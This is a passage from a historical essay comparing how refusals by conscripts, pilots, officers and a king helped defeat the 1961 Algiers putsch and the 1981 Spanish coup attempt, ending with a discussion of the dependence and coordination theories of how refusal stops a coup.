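The refusals ranged from doing nothing to open mutiny. The best evidence for mutiny comes from the historian Marius Loris Rodionoff, whose *L'insoumission pendant la guerre d'Algérie* cites a veteran's account of a revolt at Kerba against officers who had joined the putsch, and the letters of a conscript, Serge Pauthe, who described the arrest of his regiment's captains. Most of the other reports are second-hand or lack names and places.

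| What soldiers reportedly did | Who reports it | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in barracks against orders | Global Nonviolent Action Database, Zunes | Both write of most conscripts, but give no count and name no units |
| Lost orders and slowed down messages and transport | Global Nonviolent Action Database, Zunes | Plausible, but the database credits soldiers with losing the orders and Zunes credits mid-level officers |
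| Refused to pass on the rebels' signals; seized an arms depot in Constantine; threw a grenade into a rebel colonel's command post | Mitsuishi, after Horne | Specific incidents, at second hand |
| Set up committees to run their regiments | Global Nonviolent Action Database, Zunes | No regiment named |
| Arrested officers or mutinied | Loris Rodionoff | A named place, a veteran's account and a conscript's letters |
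| Signed a pledge of loyalty to the government | Global Nonviolent Action Database | At least one soldier handed round a petition |

Some of these accounts draw on others, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The database relies on Sharp, on a 1975 article by Adam Roberts and on one history of the period. Mitsuishi uses Sharp and the database. An error in one of the early accounts could be repeated in the later ones.

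Mouillé gives better evidence of how widespread the hostility was, because he tried to find out at the time. He sent messages to all the gendarmerie companies in his region asking which regiments had joined the putsch. The Foreign Legion and the parachute units had joined. In the other units, the officers were divided and the troops were "frankly hostile". He wrote this down later and is rather proud of his own part, claiming that his office was the government's only reliable link with Algeria, but he had no particular reason to flatter the conscripts.

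Hostility did not always lead to action. Loris Rodionoff has also written a book on disobedience in Algeria, based on 1,069 judgments of the military court in Constantine and 38 private diaries and sets of letters. Sacriste (2024), in *Marius Loris-Rodionoff, Désobéir en guerre d'Algérie*, summarises its findings on the putsch. The conscripts did not oppose it as a bloc. Only four regiments rebelled against their commanders, and a minority of conscripts supported the generals. Conscripts often defied their sergeants during the war, but mostly for practical rather than political reasons. They also generally accepted military service, and in a typical year of the war only three to five in every thousand failed to report.

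Not all of the hundreds of thousands of conscripts who stayed in their barracks were resisting. Some had probably received no order from the plotters that they could refuse. The army had scattered many of its conscripts over some 5,000 small posts to hold the countryside, and kept the paratroopers and legionnaires as a mobile reserve. A conscript who stayed at his post and kept guarding it against the FLN was doing roughly what the generals wanted.

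The conscripts could do more damage in signals, transport and supply, where a few men could hold up a whole headquarters. They were also a danger to officers thinking of joining the coup. People painted warnings on barracks across Algeria that the enlisted men could not be counted on. A colonel who had read one and heard about the arrests elsewhere had to wonder whether he would still command his regiment the next day.

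### The planes that left

The departure of the aircraft did more measurable harm to the plotters than anything the conscripts did. Challe started with 45 Noratlas transports, large planes suited to paratroopers, and two further groups of transport aircraft. The pilots flew them to France one after another. Zunes and the database put the loss at more than half of all fighters and transports, but Horne writes that by Tuesday no troop-carrying planes were left in Algeria, and even the flying ambulances were gone. Other pilots blocked the airfields or faked engine failure.

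This refusal meets the tests for being pivotal better than any other. It came before Challe gave up, and it removed the only means he had left of reaching France after Faure's force dispersed. Without it, he could have tried to reach France, though he might still have hesitated.

It is harder to say who was behind the aircraft leaving. Accounts of nonviolent resistance group it with the conscripts' disobedience, but the pilots of large transports were very unlikely to be conscripts, and most were probably career airmen. A single pilot may leave on his own initiative, but whole groups of aircraft left within about two days. This suggests that some base commanders ordered the flights or at least knowingly allowed them, though the published accounts do not settle the question. If they did, part of what looks like mass refusal was elite defection.

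### Officers who waited

Before the putsch, only one regional commander had offered Challe his support. In Oran, in the west, two parachute regiments he was counting on to take over the province refused the order to advance. Mouillé reports that the regional headquarters in Constantine went over to Challe completely, but Horne describes the region's submission as half-hearted. The navy stayed neutral from the first day.

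Although the gendarmes were mostly loyal, their commanders in Algiers and Oran sent Paris no information and waited to see who would win. Mouillé is sarcastic about their courage. A few officers took risks for the government. General Simon, who commanded an area in the Kabylie mountains, drove to Mouillé's barracks in Constantine by night, escorted by two armoured cars, and moved into a spare room.

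In Berlin in 1920, the generals who stood aside helped Kapp, because he needed only an open road into the city. Challe needed active support from his fellow officers, because the regiments around Algiers could not by themselves hold a territory larger than France, continue fighting the FLN and threaten Paris. Commanders who waited therefore hurt Challe, whatever their sympathies.

These officers had their own reasons to wait. Horne thinks the plotters overestimated their influence on serving officers, who still had careers to lose. Three of the four leaders made a poor impression in the newsreels. Grau describes them on the balcony before a cheering crowd, looking apprehensive, as if they could not believe they had taken power.

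Challe was already very short of regiments on Sunday morning. De Gaulle did not speak until that evening, so neither his speech nor the conscripts' response to it can explain the shortage. Some officers may have guessed that their men would not follow them, but the simplest explanation is that the generals had failed to win over most of their colleagues by then.

The speech still mattered to the officers. Horne notes that it gave wavering officers a good excuse to make up their minds. When units withdrew their support on Monday, their commanders had heard a direct order from the head of state and could see how their men were taking it. Zunes suspects that the neutral officers would have supported the putsch if it had looked more promising. He thinks they could see from the resistance that they would have to kill unarmed civilians and arrest prominent people, and that there were soldiers and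 officials they could not trust. This is probably right about Monday and Tuesday, when the waverers chose a side, but it does not explain what happened over the weekend.

### What else the plotters lacked

Challe also had no way of supplying Algeria for long. Mouillé expected a blockade as soon as he heard of the putsch, and sent his wife to stock up on flour, sugar, coffee and oil. The government imposed one on Monday. The putsch collapsed too soon for shortages to have caused its failure, but anyone deciding whether to join could see them coming.

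The plotters had made few plans for after they took Algiers, and they had not coordinated with the militant settlers who supported them. They also misjudged the mood in France. Both sides were reluctant to shed French blood, which gave everyone else time to refuse. According to the database, when rebel and loyal units came close to fighting, the loyal troops often withdrew to prevent a civil war.

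During that time, civil servants in Algiers hid files, stayed away from work or resigned to avoid appearing to support the plotters, much as officials in Berlin had done. But Challe needed aircraft and regiments more urgently than officials' signatures, and no one has shown that their refusal changed any of his decisions.

### One hour without work

French parties and unions held mass meetings over the weekend and called a one-hour strike for Monday 24 April. About 10 million people are said to have taken part, which would make the strike nearly as large as that of 1920, but no published count supports this figure either.

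In 1920 the strikers cut off light, trains and newspapers for days in the city Kapp was trying to govern. The 1961 strike lasted only an hour, took place in a country the plotters did not control, and deprived Challe's headquarters in Algiers of nothing. The unions had also announced in advance when it would end, so it put no pressure on him to give way.

Any effect the strike had must have come from what it signalled. It showed Challe that if he landed in France, the unions could stop the country for much longer than an hour. It may also have reassured the government, and it gave hesitant officers another reason to think that the generals would lose. But about three quarters of French voters had approved de Gaulle's Algerian policy in a referendum in January, so the public's position could not have greatly surprised anyone. What the strike newly showed was that the unions could mobilise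 people within two days. Even this depended partly on de Gaulle, since the anarchist editorial attributes the strike's success more to his firmness than to the appeals for it.

The timing also suggests that the strike did not cause the putsch to fail. Challe had learned on Monday morning that he could not invade France, and the strike began at five that afternoon. The general who vouched for the troops in Germany did so a few hours after the strike, but he may well have been loyal all along. None of the accounts describes the plotters changing their plans because of the strike. The putsch would very probably have failed without it.

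### Who gets the credit

The Global Nonviolent Action Database attributes the putsch's defeat largely to nonviolent resistance by citizens, soldiers and civil servants in both France and Algeria. The journalist Alexander Werth, whom Mitsuishi quotes, called 23 April the great turning point, because hundreds of thousands of conscripts heard de Gaulle and resolved to defy the generals. Others give de Gaulle the most credit, as Vaïsse (2011) does in the title of a book based on newly declassified archives, *Comment de Gaulle fit échouer le putsch d'Alger* ("How de Gaulle made the Algiers putsch fail"). Mitsuishi goes further and sees a deliberate strategy of passive resistance on de Gaulle's part. That is hard to reconcile with de Gaulle's call for "all means" and his order two days later that his troops shoot.

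Grau argues that the plotters were dangerous and that many officers had come to share their outlook over the previous decade. He thinks the triumphal Gaullist account, in which a strong republic brushed aside a few desperate fascists, hides this. De Gaulle himself dismissed the plotters as a handful of retired generals. Grau also blames the plotters' quick defeat on their own divisions and hesitancy.

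Most of those who told the story at the time had a reason to prefer one version. The government could credit de Gaulle if radio had defeated the coup, and the left could be proud if citizens in uniform had stopped it. Officers who had waited to see who would win made poor heroes for anyone, which may be why popular accounts say so little about them. But a statement published on 6 May by the left-wing Parti socialiste unifié (1961), which opposed the war, praised the many conscripts who had disobeyed illegal orders, and then the career officers and sergeants who had done the same.

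If the conscripts had obeyed every order, but the aircraft had still left and the regional commanders had still held back, Challe would have been stuck in Algeria under a blockade. He might have lasted some weeks, but he could hardly have overthrown the government in Paris. If instead the commanders and aircrews had joined him and only the conscripts had refused, he could have landed paratroopers near Paris on Sunday, when the capital had little more than old tanks to defend it. Conscripts in the Algerian countryside could not have prevented that, although they might soon have made Algeria impossible to hold.

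The commanders' and aircrews' refusal was therefore more likely to have been pivotal than the conscripts', at least for the survival of the government in Paris. The conscripts probably determined how fast the putsch collapsed in Algeria, because they made it unsafe for wavering officers to side with the generals. De Gaulle's broadcast helped with both groups, but it would have achieved much less if Challe had already had the army's support on Sunday morning.

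### The army afterwards

The government broke up two parachute divisions and dismissed or suspended 524 officers and 574 non-commissioned officers. The general in charge of the gendarmes in Algeria also lost his post, because he had waited, and Mouillé's colonel replaced him.

Loris Rodionoff finds that the putsch ruined the army's standing with conscripts, and that disobedience rose sharply when offensive operations stopped between May and August 1961. From 1962, soldiers in the regiments still in Algeria went on strike and demanded to go home. In 1966 the army adopted new rules of discipline, which restated the soldier's duty to obey and recognised his right to disobey an illegal order.

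## The refusal of commanders and the king in Spain in 1981

In Algiers, the commanders who waited did more damage to the putsch than popular accounts suggest. In Spain twenty years later, the outcome depended almost entirely on commanders, because the attempt began in the evening and was over by the next midday, and most people spent the night indoors. King Juan Carlos ordered the army to defend the constitution. His refusal to back the coup was probably pivotal, but the army's obedience was far from complete, contrary to the familiar account. Several of the generals who received his orders would have liked the coup to succeed, and they seem to have held back partly because they could not count on one another.

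### The raid on parliament and the tanks in Valencia

At 6.23 p.m. on 23 February, parliament was voting on whether to make Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo prime minister when Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero burst in with armed men of the Civil Guard, a police force under army officers. Charles Powell (2019), in *The 1981 coup d'état and trial in Spain*, counts some 320 guards, about half of whom entered the chamber. They fired at the ceiling and took the cabinet and all 350 deputies hostage. Tejero shouted that he was acting in the name of the king. The policemen at the doors thought the raid was an anti-terrorist operation and did not resist.

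Spain's intelligence service, CESID (2026), got several of its people into the building to talk to Tejero's men, and concluded that only a minority were committed and that the rest had been misled about why they were there. CESID wanted to tell the guards over loudspeakers outside that the country was calm and the rising had failed. Its report on its own conduct should be read with some caution, because at least six of its officers had known of the coup or planned to support it, according to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026).

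At a quarter to seven General Jaime Milans del Bosch, who commanded the Valencia military region, declared a state of emergency. He said there was a vacuum of power and he would keep order until he received instructions from the king. He imposed a curfew, banned political and union activity and put public employees under military discipline. About 2,000 soldiers and fifty vehicles moved into the city, as Ara's *Everyone freeze!* (2026) recounts.

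Milans invoked the king because General Alfonso Armada had led him to believe that the king approved. Armada had run the royal household until 1977 and had just become deputy chief of the army staff, so the claim was plausible. Armada planned for Tejero's raid to create an emergency and for the army to occupy the streets to keep order. He would go to the king's residence, the Zarzuela Palace, and then offer himself to parliament as the head of a government that could end the crisis. He needed an armoured division in Madrid and the support of the generals who commanded the other regions.

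### The division outside Madrid

The Brunete Armoured Division, stationed near Madrid, was the best-equipped unit in the Spanish army. Its commander, General Juste, was not one of the plotters, but his chief of staff was. A former commander, General Luis Torres Rojas, had travelled from the far north-west to lead the division into the capital, and he assured Juste that the king supported the operation. At five o'clock, well before the raid, CESID had learned of an order in Juste's name confining the division's units to barracks.

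At about seven Juste telephoned the palace. A chronology of that night's calls, which the government declassified in 2026, describes the conversation, and Correa (2026), in *Juan Carlos I prohibió al general Armada acudir a Zarzuela*, quotes it at length. Juste kept asking whether Armada was there and showed less interest in reporting on his division. The king's secretary, General Sabino Fernández Campo, told him that Armada was certainly not there. "This changes the situation completely," Juste replied. The units preparing to move on Madrid stood down, although some of the division's soldiers had already occupied the state television headquarters.

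Powell writes that Juste's call alerted the palace to Armada's part in the plot. But according to the chronology, Armada had telephoned the king between half past six and seven and asked to come to the palace, and the king had told him to stay at his post. If the chronology has the order right, Juan Carlos turned Armada away before he had much reason to suspect him. He decided only after Juste's call that Armada must on no account come. The first refusal may have been just a sensible answer to an officer who was proposing to leave army headquarters in a crisis. But without it, the palace would have answered yes to Juste's question, and Juste would probably have let his tanks go.

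### The calls from the palace

The Spanish cabinet declassified its papers on the coup attempt on 24 February 2026, one day after the forty-fifth anniversary. BOE's *Orden PJC/125/2026, de 24 de febrero* (2026) sets out the decision, which covers every document on the subject. Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono (2026), in *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years*, report that the first release contained 153 documents, roughly a quarter of those located so far, and no sound recordings. The trial file remains closed. The release also lacks any transcript of the king's conversations with the regional commanders, which would be the best evidence of what he told them and how they answered. The palace chronology is unsigned and gives the palace's side.

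It describes Juan Carlos hearing the raid on the radio. After Juste's call he wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff to direct the military response, and he began contacting the regional commanders himself. General Antonio Elícegui, the commander in Zaragoza, later testified that the king rang him at about eight and said that people were using the royal name falsely and that he had authorised nothing. According to Elícegui, the king told him to work with the civilian governors, take orders only from the Joint Chiefs, and speak to the king before carrying out any of their orders he doubted.

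At 8.20 Fernández Campo reached Tejero in parliament, demanded that he give up and asked why he had invoked the king. Tejero answered that he took orders only from Milans and hung up, as Libertad Digital's *Fracasa la operación contra la monarquía con la desclasificación de los papeles del 23-F* (2026) reports from the same chronology. The king also decided to send all the regional commanders a telex. It confirmed that he had told the civil authorities and the Joint Chiefs to maintain constitutional order, and it required the Joint Chiefs' approval for any military measure. The telex did not go out until 10.35, according to Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026). For the first four hours, generals could therefore learn the king's position only from telephone calls and rumours.

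General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, who commanded the Madrid region, learned from CESID that Milans had deployed troops. CESID also passed on a rumour that the king was a prisoner, so Quintana Lacaci contacted the palace to find out. As late as midnight, a CESID officer was suggesting to a member of Milans's staff that Milans reconsider his measures, to avoid appearing to be in league with Tejero.

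The plotters made a serious mistake by leaving the king free to use the telephone. An anonymous manuscript among the declassified papers, apparently by military sympathisers, lists "leaving the Bourbon free" as the coup's first error. El Español's *El "primer fallo" para los golpistas del 23-F* (2026) dates the planning parts of this document to November 1980, when the first step was already to cut the communications of anyone able to take decisions. But Tejero and Milans had little reason to cut the king's, since Armada had told them he was on their side.

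With the cabinet held hostage, Juan Carlos had the second-rank officials of the ministries form a provisional government under Francisco Laína, the director of state security. The historian Roberto Muñoz Bolaños, in *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F*, writes that the Joint Chiefs drafted a decree taking power themselves. By his account, the king was in favour until Fernández Campo pointed out that the armed forces would then appear to be in control. CESID was also recommending that the military authorities take control and say so on the radio. They could all have favoured this without sympathising with the coup, but Armada's plan called for a decree of this kind.

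### What the regional commanders wanted

Spain had eleven regional army commanders, known as captains general: nine on the mainland and one each in the Balearic and Canary Islands. Each could put troops on the streets of several provinces. Quintana Lacaci wrote down his impressions of all eleven. Muñoz Bolaños dates the note to the evening and night of the coup, although the past tense in places suggests that Quintana Lacaci finished it afterwards.

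| Region | Commander | Quintana Lacaci's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| First (Madrid) | Quintana Lacaci | Lawful, loyal to the king |
| Second (Seville) | Merry Gordon | Waiting for the others before joining; "thanks to Urrutia" |
| Third (Valencia) | Milans del Bosch | In revolt |
| Fourth (Barcelona) | Pascual Galmés | Lawful at heart, but would join if the fifth did |
| Fifth (Zaragoza) | Elícegui | Kept ringing to ask what Madrid would do, since "something ought to be done" |
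| Sixth (Burgos) | Polanco | Completely lawful and loyal |
| Seventh (Valladolid) | Campano | Many doubts; wanted to do more than raise the state of alert |
| Eighth (La Coruña) | Fernández Posse | Lawful at heart, but would join if the sixth did |
| Ninth (Granada) | Delgado | Completely loyal |
| Balearic Islands | De la Torre | Waiting to see; would join Milans |
| Canary Islands | González del Yerro | Doubtful, then loyal once he heard of Milans's role and Armada's ambitions |

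By this reckoning only three of the eleven were loyal without conditions. Four leaned towards the coup without having joined it, and two more would have followed a neighbouring commander. Quintana Lacaci thought Barcelona would have joined if Elícegui had brought his troops out. The commanders were in a coordination game, in which most of the undecided were watching one another as well as the king.

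The note is one man's opinion, and it reflects well on him. But he was talking to these generals during the crisis and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their disloyalty. Juan Carlos's own account has moved closer to this view. He said in a book of conversations with the writer José Luis de Vilallonga that he had no reason to doubt the captains general he had spoken to. In his recent memoirs, Ara reports, he writes that half of them favoured joining the coup but would not go against him.

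González del Yerro seems to have stayed loyal partly out of vanity. He asked Quintana Lacaci why Armada should head the government rather than another general, and Quintana Lacaci thought González del Yerro had himself in mind. One declassified document links him to a plan for another coup in June 1981.

### General Elícegui in Zaragoza

Muñoz Bolaños argues that the coup failed because the army's leadership was divided. He thinks the generals who wanted to support it held back because they would have had to confront colleagues who did not. His main example is Elícegui, and he makes the same argument about Campano's region in *La VII Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23F*.

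Elícegui had told his senior officers in October 1980 that the army might soon have to step in again to correct the country's course. Two weeks before the coup, he met Milans in Madrid. On the evening of the coup, Milans telephoned him and said that they had to prevent a massacre in parliament and that he was about to issue a proclamation. Elícegui replied that he would have to find out more first.

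He had unusually powerful forces nearby because part of the Brunete division was on exercises outside Zaragoza, with more than 100 tanks and 18 self-propelled guns. Its officers came to his headquarters, and he placed them under his command. A Civil Guard commander who was present remembered them pressing their colleagues to bring the troops out.

Elícegui then responded to the king's call by summoning the civilian governor, falsely claiming that the king had told him to. The governor at first refused to leave his post and went only when Laína told him to. The governor later told the Civil Guard commander that the officers had almost hit him.

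At about nine Elícegui received the order to keep his troops in barracks. Five minutes later Brunete units left their quarters outside the city. Pascual Galmés, who had once commanded the division, phoned from Barcelona to ask what was going on, and Elícegui told him that the unit had no ammunition and nothing was happening. The governor and the local Civil Guard chiefs asked the regional air force commander, who had opposed the coup from the start, to help stop the column. By half past nine the column had turned back of its own accord.

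Nobody has shown who ordered the units out or why they returned. Muñoz Bolaños suggests that they returned because no general elsewhere except Milans had made a similar move, or because the officers had heard that Armada's plan was under way again. The first explanation fits his thesis well but is still a guess. Armada's account, given twenty years later, of what Elícegui told him is better evidence. Elícegui said that he was not going to do anything, but that he thought it was a dirty trick to leave Milans on his own.

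Elícegui's sympathies are reasonably certain, but his motive for holding back is less so. Armada and Milans, two of the main witnesses to his support, had good reason to show that respected generals had agreed with them. Muñoz Bolaños also relies heavily on the trial file, which Tejero's lawyer gave him, and other historians cannot easily check his copy while the official one stays closed.

Other officers in Zaragoza did not waver. General Luis Pinilla, who ran the military academy there, was a convinced democrat. His head of studies favoured the coup, and Pinilla feared that his opponents would get rid of him. He still let several musicians from the academy's band go into town that evening to play in a zarzuela, a Spanish light opera.

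### Why Tejero turned Armada away

With the Brunete division in barracks and most of the regions quiet, Armada tried to save his plan by negotiating. He told the palace that he had a duty to form a government to avoid bloodshed. Fernández Campo objected that a vote at gunpoint would have no legal value, but this did not seem to trouble Armada. Since Tejero would deal only with Milans or Armada, the authorities eventually let Armada go to parliament, where he arrived at about half past midnight.

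Armada had kept the plotters together by telling them different things. Tejero wanted the army to take over. Armada now showed him a list of ministers that included Socialists and Communists, and offered to fly him and his men out of the country. Tejero told him the proposal was a botched job and would not let him speak to the deputies. Milans urged Tejero by telephone to accept, which made him angrier. Telecinco's *Los golpistas del 23F consideraban al rey Juan Carlos "un objetivo a batir y anular"* (2026) quotes a call in which Tejero described Armada as a bungler. The far-right civilian he was speaking to agreed that Armada could not be trusted and wanted to be president at any price.

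Powell thinks this quarrel doomed the coup. It probably does not explain why the army had not risen, since the armoured division had stood down more than five hours earlier. But it may well have prevented frightened deputies from voting for a government under Armada. Milans testified that he had sounded out the captains general about such a government, and that nearly all of them except González del Yerro agreed. A general could keep his soldiers in barracks, as the king required, and still welcome a new government chosen in this way. Tejero's refusal to let the coup end in that compromise was an unusual kind of elite defection, because he had started the coup himself.

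The deputies might of course have refused Armada themselves. He never got the chance to ask them.

### The address and the surrender

Juan Carlos had wanted to speak to the country early, but the rebel soldiers did not leave the television headquarters until well after nine. A camera crew reached the palace at 11.35 p.m. and recorded him shortly after midnight, and his address was broadcast at about a quarter past one. He appeared as commander-in-chief and said that the Crown could not tolerate any attempt to interrupt the democratic process by force.

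Some critics suspect that the king waited to see who would win, or that he recorded a second message in case the coup succeeded. Powell finds no evidence for either claim. The king recorded the address before the palace knew how Armada had fared in parliament, which makes it hard to believe he was waiting for a result.

The king's speech probably changed few commanders' minds, because they had already heard from him by telephone or telex. But it made it harder for him to back down, and the plotters could no longer tell their men that he supported them. Milans held out for some time after the speech. The king spoke to him three times that night and sent him a telex saying that any coup was "against the king" and that he would neither abdicate nor leave Spain. The king also warned Milans that he himself could no longer turn back. Elícegui testified that by half past four in the morning Laína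 could report that Milans had withdrawn his troops.

Some of the rebels held out. Major Ricardo Pardo Zancada of the Brunete division had driven to parliament with a column of military police to join Tejero when the coup was already lost. He surrendered at about nine on the morning of 24 February, after securing immunity for his men. Tejero surrendered soon afterwards, on condition that the lower-ranking guards would not face trial, and insisted that Armada receive his surrender in person. Some of the guards left by a window. The deputies walked out around midday, nearly eighteen hours after the raid.

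### A night indoors

Most Spaniards went home when they heard the news and stayed by the telephone and the radio. The evening became known as the night of the transistors. People had also followed the coup in Algeria by radio, but in Spain the listeners were mainly civilians. The radio network SER had been broadcasting the parliamentary vote live and kept the sound on during the raid.

People had good reason to be afraid. Anyone over fifty could remember the civil war of 1936 to 1939, and the dictatorship that followed had executed tens of thousands of its opponents. Party and union officials expected to be among the first victims of a successful coup and spent the evening destroying membership lists. Some in Catalonia and the Basque Country drove to France. The national party leaders, who might have called people into the streets, were hostages in parliament.

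The king later recalled that members of Comisiones Obreras, a large union federation, telephoned him several times before his address and told him they were burning their files and taking to the hills. "Above all, don't do that!" he answered, and assured them that he had matters under control. This is his own recollection, and in it he discouraged flight and perhaps armed resistance. It does not show that he talked the unions out of a general strike they had ready.

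A strike would have had little time to work. The raid came after most people had finished work and Tejero surrendered the next morning, whereas German workers in 1920 needed about two days to shut their country down. There were some stoppages in Spain too. *Cantabria en los papeles desclasificados del 23F* (Allende, 2026) finds union action in the northern region of Cantabria among the events that the police recorded, but nobody has linked the stoppages to a decision by the plotters.

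Spaniards stayed at home, which gave the plotters the passivity that a coup needs from most of the population. Crowds might have encouraged the loyal officers, but they might also have helped the plotters. Milans had said his tanks were needed to keep order, and the plotters meant to use the same pretext in Madrid. A riot could have given a reason to act to a commander like Elícegui, who kept saying that something ought to be done.

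The large demonstrations came on 27 February, three days after the surrender, when about 3 million people marched in cities across Spain in support of democracy and the king. They came too late to help defeat the coup, but they may have discouraged later plotters.

### The divided army of July 1936

A coup that divides the army can lead to civil war, as it did in Spain in 1936. When officers rose against the Republic that July, only 4 of the 18 divisional generals and 14 of the 56 brigade generals took part. Of some 15,300 officers of all ranks, just over half clearly supported the rising. The rebels lost in most of the large cities, including Madrid, Barcelona and Valencia, where loyal forces fought alongside armed members of parties and unions. Refusal was widespread enough to keep the rebels from seizing the state, but not to make them give up. The war lasted nearly three years, and Powell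 cites an estimate of almost 600,000 dead.

Muñoz Bolaños argues that disagreement among generals held back those who favoured a coup, but generals also disagreed in 1936 and some rebelled anyway. His answer is that the captains general of 1981 remembered the civil war. Almost all of them had joined the rising as cadets. They knew that a commander who brought out his troops against a colleague might start another war, whereas the rebels of 1936 had not expected a long war.

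The king played on this fear in his message to Milans, warning that anyone who rebelled was prepared to provoke a civil war and would bear the responsibility. Unlike anyone in 1936, he could also appeal to both sides. Many conservative officers disliked the constitution but accepted Juan Carlos as their commander-in-chief because Franco had chosen him. Quintana Lacaci later told the defence minister that Franco had ordered him to obey his successor, Juan Carlos, who had then ordered him to stop the coup. He said he would have stormed parliament if the king had told him to.

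### Whether the king's order decided it

Quintana Lacaci's remark is also the best reason to think that the king's refusal was pivotal, because it shows that the most important loyal general was at least as loyal to the king as to the law. If Juan Carlos had endorsed the coup, Quintana Lacaci would have obeyed him, Juste would have had no reason to hesitate, and the generals who were waiting would have had no one to fear. The division in the army that Muñoz Bolaños describes would mostly have disappeared.

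It is harder to say what would have happened if the king had stayed silent, or if the plotters had cut his telephone. Juste might still have been suspicious when he could not find Armada. Polanco in Burgos and Delgado in Granada might have held to the constitution without being told. But the undecided commanders would have been hearing mainly from Milans, who claimed royal approval and had tanks in the streets to back up the claim. Zaragoza had many armoured units and Barcelona was ready to follow it, so the coup would have had a good chance of spreading before anyone contradicted him.

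The familiar account is right that the king gave the order, but it overstates how readily commanders obeyed. His opposition deprived the plotters of their central claim, that he backed them, and gave the loyal generals a clear line to hold. It did not make Elícegui loyal. He was told at eight o'clock that the king had authorised nothing, and an hour later tanks under his command were on the move. He and others like him probably stayed out of the coup in the end because they knew that Madrid, Burgos and Granada would not join, and those regions held firm at least partly because of the king. The loyal commanders were therefore pivotal along with the king, whose calls might have changed little without reliable generals.

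The simpler version suited nearly everyone because it spared the generals who had waited and gave a democratic justification to a monarchy that owed its existence to Franco. On the evening of 24 February, Juan Carlos asked the party leaders to make sure that the public did not take the whole army for plotters, and Powell traces the story of a few bad apples in a loyal force to this request. Belda Pérez-Pedrero (2012), in *23 de febrero de 1981*, objects that such accounts give the Crown an almost absolute role in defeating the coup. The defendants claimed that the king had been behind the plot, but no one has proved it, and the papers released in 2026 do not support it. One of those papers records CESID's suspicion that he secretly met some of the plotters before the trial to protect the Crown.

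### What happened to the generals

A military court tried 32 officers and one civilian in 1982 and sentenced Milans and Tejero to thirty years each. It gave Armada six years, which the civilian Supreme Court later raised to thirty. Elícegui never stood trial. The government had already moved him out of his command in September 1981, under a new law on retirement ages, and replaced him with a general whose conduct during the coup had been at least as ambiguous.

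Other officers went on plotting. Shortly before the election of October 1982, the authorities uncovered a plan by three senior officers to set up a junta under Milans. They planned to storm the king's palace and the prime minister's residence and force both men to stand down. The plotters of 1981, by contrast, had relied on the king's name and left him able to use a telephone.

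## How a refusal stops a coup

Kapp held Berlin but could not get the money to pay his soldiers. General Elícegui in Zaragoza had more than a hundred tanks, but he probably kept them back because too few other generals were joining the coup. A refusal can therefore hurt a coup by taking away something the plotters need to govern, or by convincing officers that the coup will lose. Scholars have built a theory on each of these effects. Those who study what plotters need tend to credit the public when a coup fails, while those who study what officers expect tend to credit officers.

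### Taking away what a government needs

The dependence theory, which comes mainly from Gene Sharp, starts from the premise that a ruler depends on other people's work and obedience. Those people can withdraw both, even under threat, because the ruler needs someone to carry out the threat.

Plotters are also weaker than an established dictator, because in the first hours and days they do not yet control all the security forces and have had no time to replace people who refuse. Holding the buildings is not enough to govern, so Zunes advises people resisting a coup to defend the society rather than a particular building. He concedes that opponents of a coup usually have to improvise, while a movement against a dictator may have years to train organisers.

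The main objection to the dependence theory is that plotters depend on some people far more than on others. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models a coup as a contest within the elite, in which a person's influence comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power. In this model, a large unarmed crowd has no more influence than a small one. But the model is about who can seize the state, while the dependence theory is mostly about what happens afterwards.

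Time is a bigger difficulty, since many coups are over before a strike can take hold. Plotters with enough loyal troops may also be able to outlast or suppress the resistance. Zunes describes the campaigns against the coups in Honduras in 2009 and the Maldives in 2012 as impressive, but the new rulers crushed both. These campaigns may have failed because too few people refused, or the wrong ones, but if supporters of the theory explain every defeat this way, no outcome could count against it. To test the theory, we have to say beforehand which work the plotters need and how long they can do without it.

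The theory also doesn't explain why people refuse together. A clerk who refuses alone risks his job or his life and barely inconveniences the plotters. He is much safer if the whole ministry refuses, so he has to guess what his colleagues will do, and generals face the same problem.

### Joining the side that will win

Naunihal Singh developed his coordination theory against two older views, which Orbach summarises. Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known handbook on coups, treated them as battles that the more skilful side wins. Others have treated them as violent elections, in which officers back the side they agree with. Singh objects to the comparison with battles because both sides in a coup belong to the same nation and want to rule it intact. They avoid using much force, and usually surrender or flee when they start losing. He also objects to the comparison with elections, because he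 interviewed officers in Ghana who had fought for and against several coups, and most said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They joined the side that was more likely to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers.

Plotters therefore try to persuade each officer that almost everyone else has already joined. According to a review of Singh's book in Good Authority, a political science site, this is why they seize the main radio station. If enough officers believe the announcement, they join too, which makes it true.

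Popular support protects a government from a coup much less than one might expect. The Good Authority reviewer once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because polls showed an overwhelming majority against military rule, but admitted this was a mistake after Singh replied. Popular plotters can also fail. Singh cites Hugo Chávez, whose attempt against the Venezuelan president Carlos Andrés Pérez had wide support but failed, in Singh's view, because the plotters garbled their message.

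If Singh is right, a refusal weakens a coup most when others hear of it. The plotters lose one regiment if a general secretly keeps his at home, but they may lose several more if he announces his refusal on the radio.

The main objection to the coordination theory is that it doesn't explain where officers' expectations come from. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points to a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. The plotters controlled the broadcasts and, according to Singh, nearly succeeded, but loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them. In her view, the officers' loyalty mattered more than the plotters' messaging. She also suggests that plotters may fail to make a convincing announcement because the government is popular.

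Orbach makes a similar point using the July 1944 attempt to overthrow Hitler. The conspirators told officers that the entire army had joined them, which influenced many at first. Then Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the radio that Hitler had survived. The conspirators kept claiming universal support, but no officer could believe that the German army would rise against Hitler while he was alive.

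These examples seem to me to amend Singh's theory more than refute it. An officer may ignore his own convictions and act only on his guesses about what other officers will do. But he bases those guesses partly on what he thinks the others believe in, which would be little help in predicting their actions if nobody had convictions.

Another weak point, which Sutton (2016) identifies in *Seizing Power*, a review with the same title as Singh's book, is the theory's assumption that both factions in an army care more about avoiding bloodshed among soldiers than about their own beliefs and interests. This was mostly true of Spain's generals in 1981, but not of those who rebelled in 1936.

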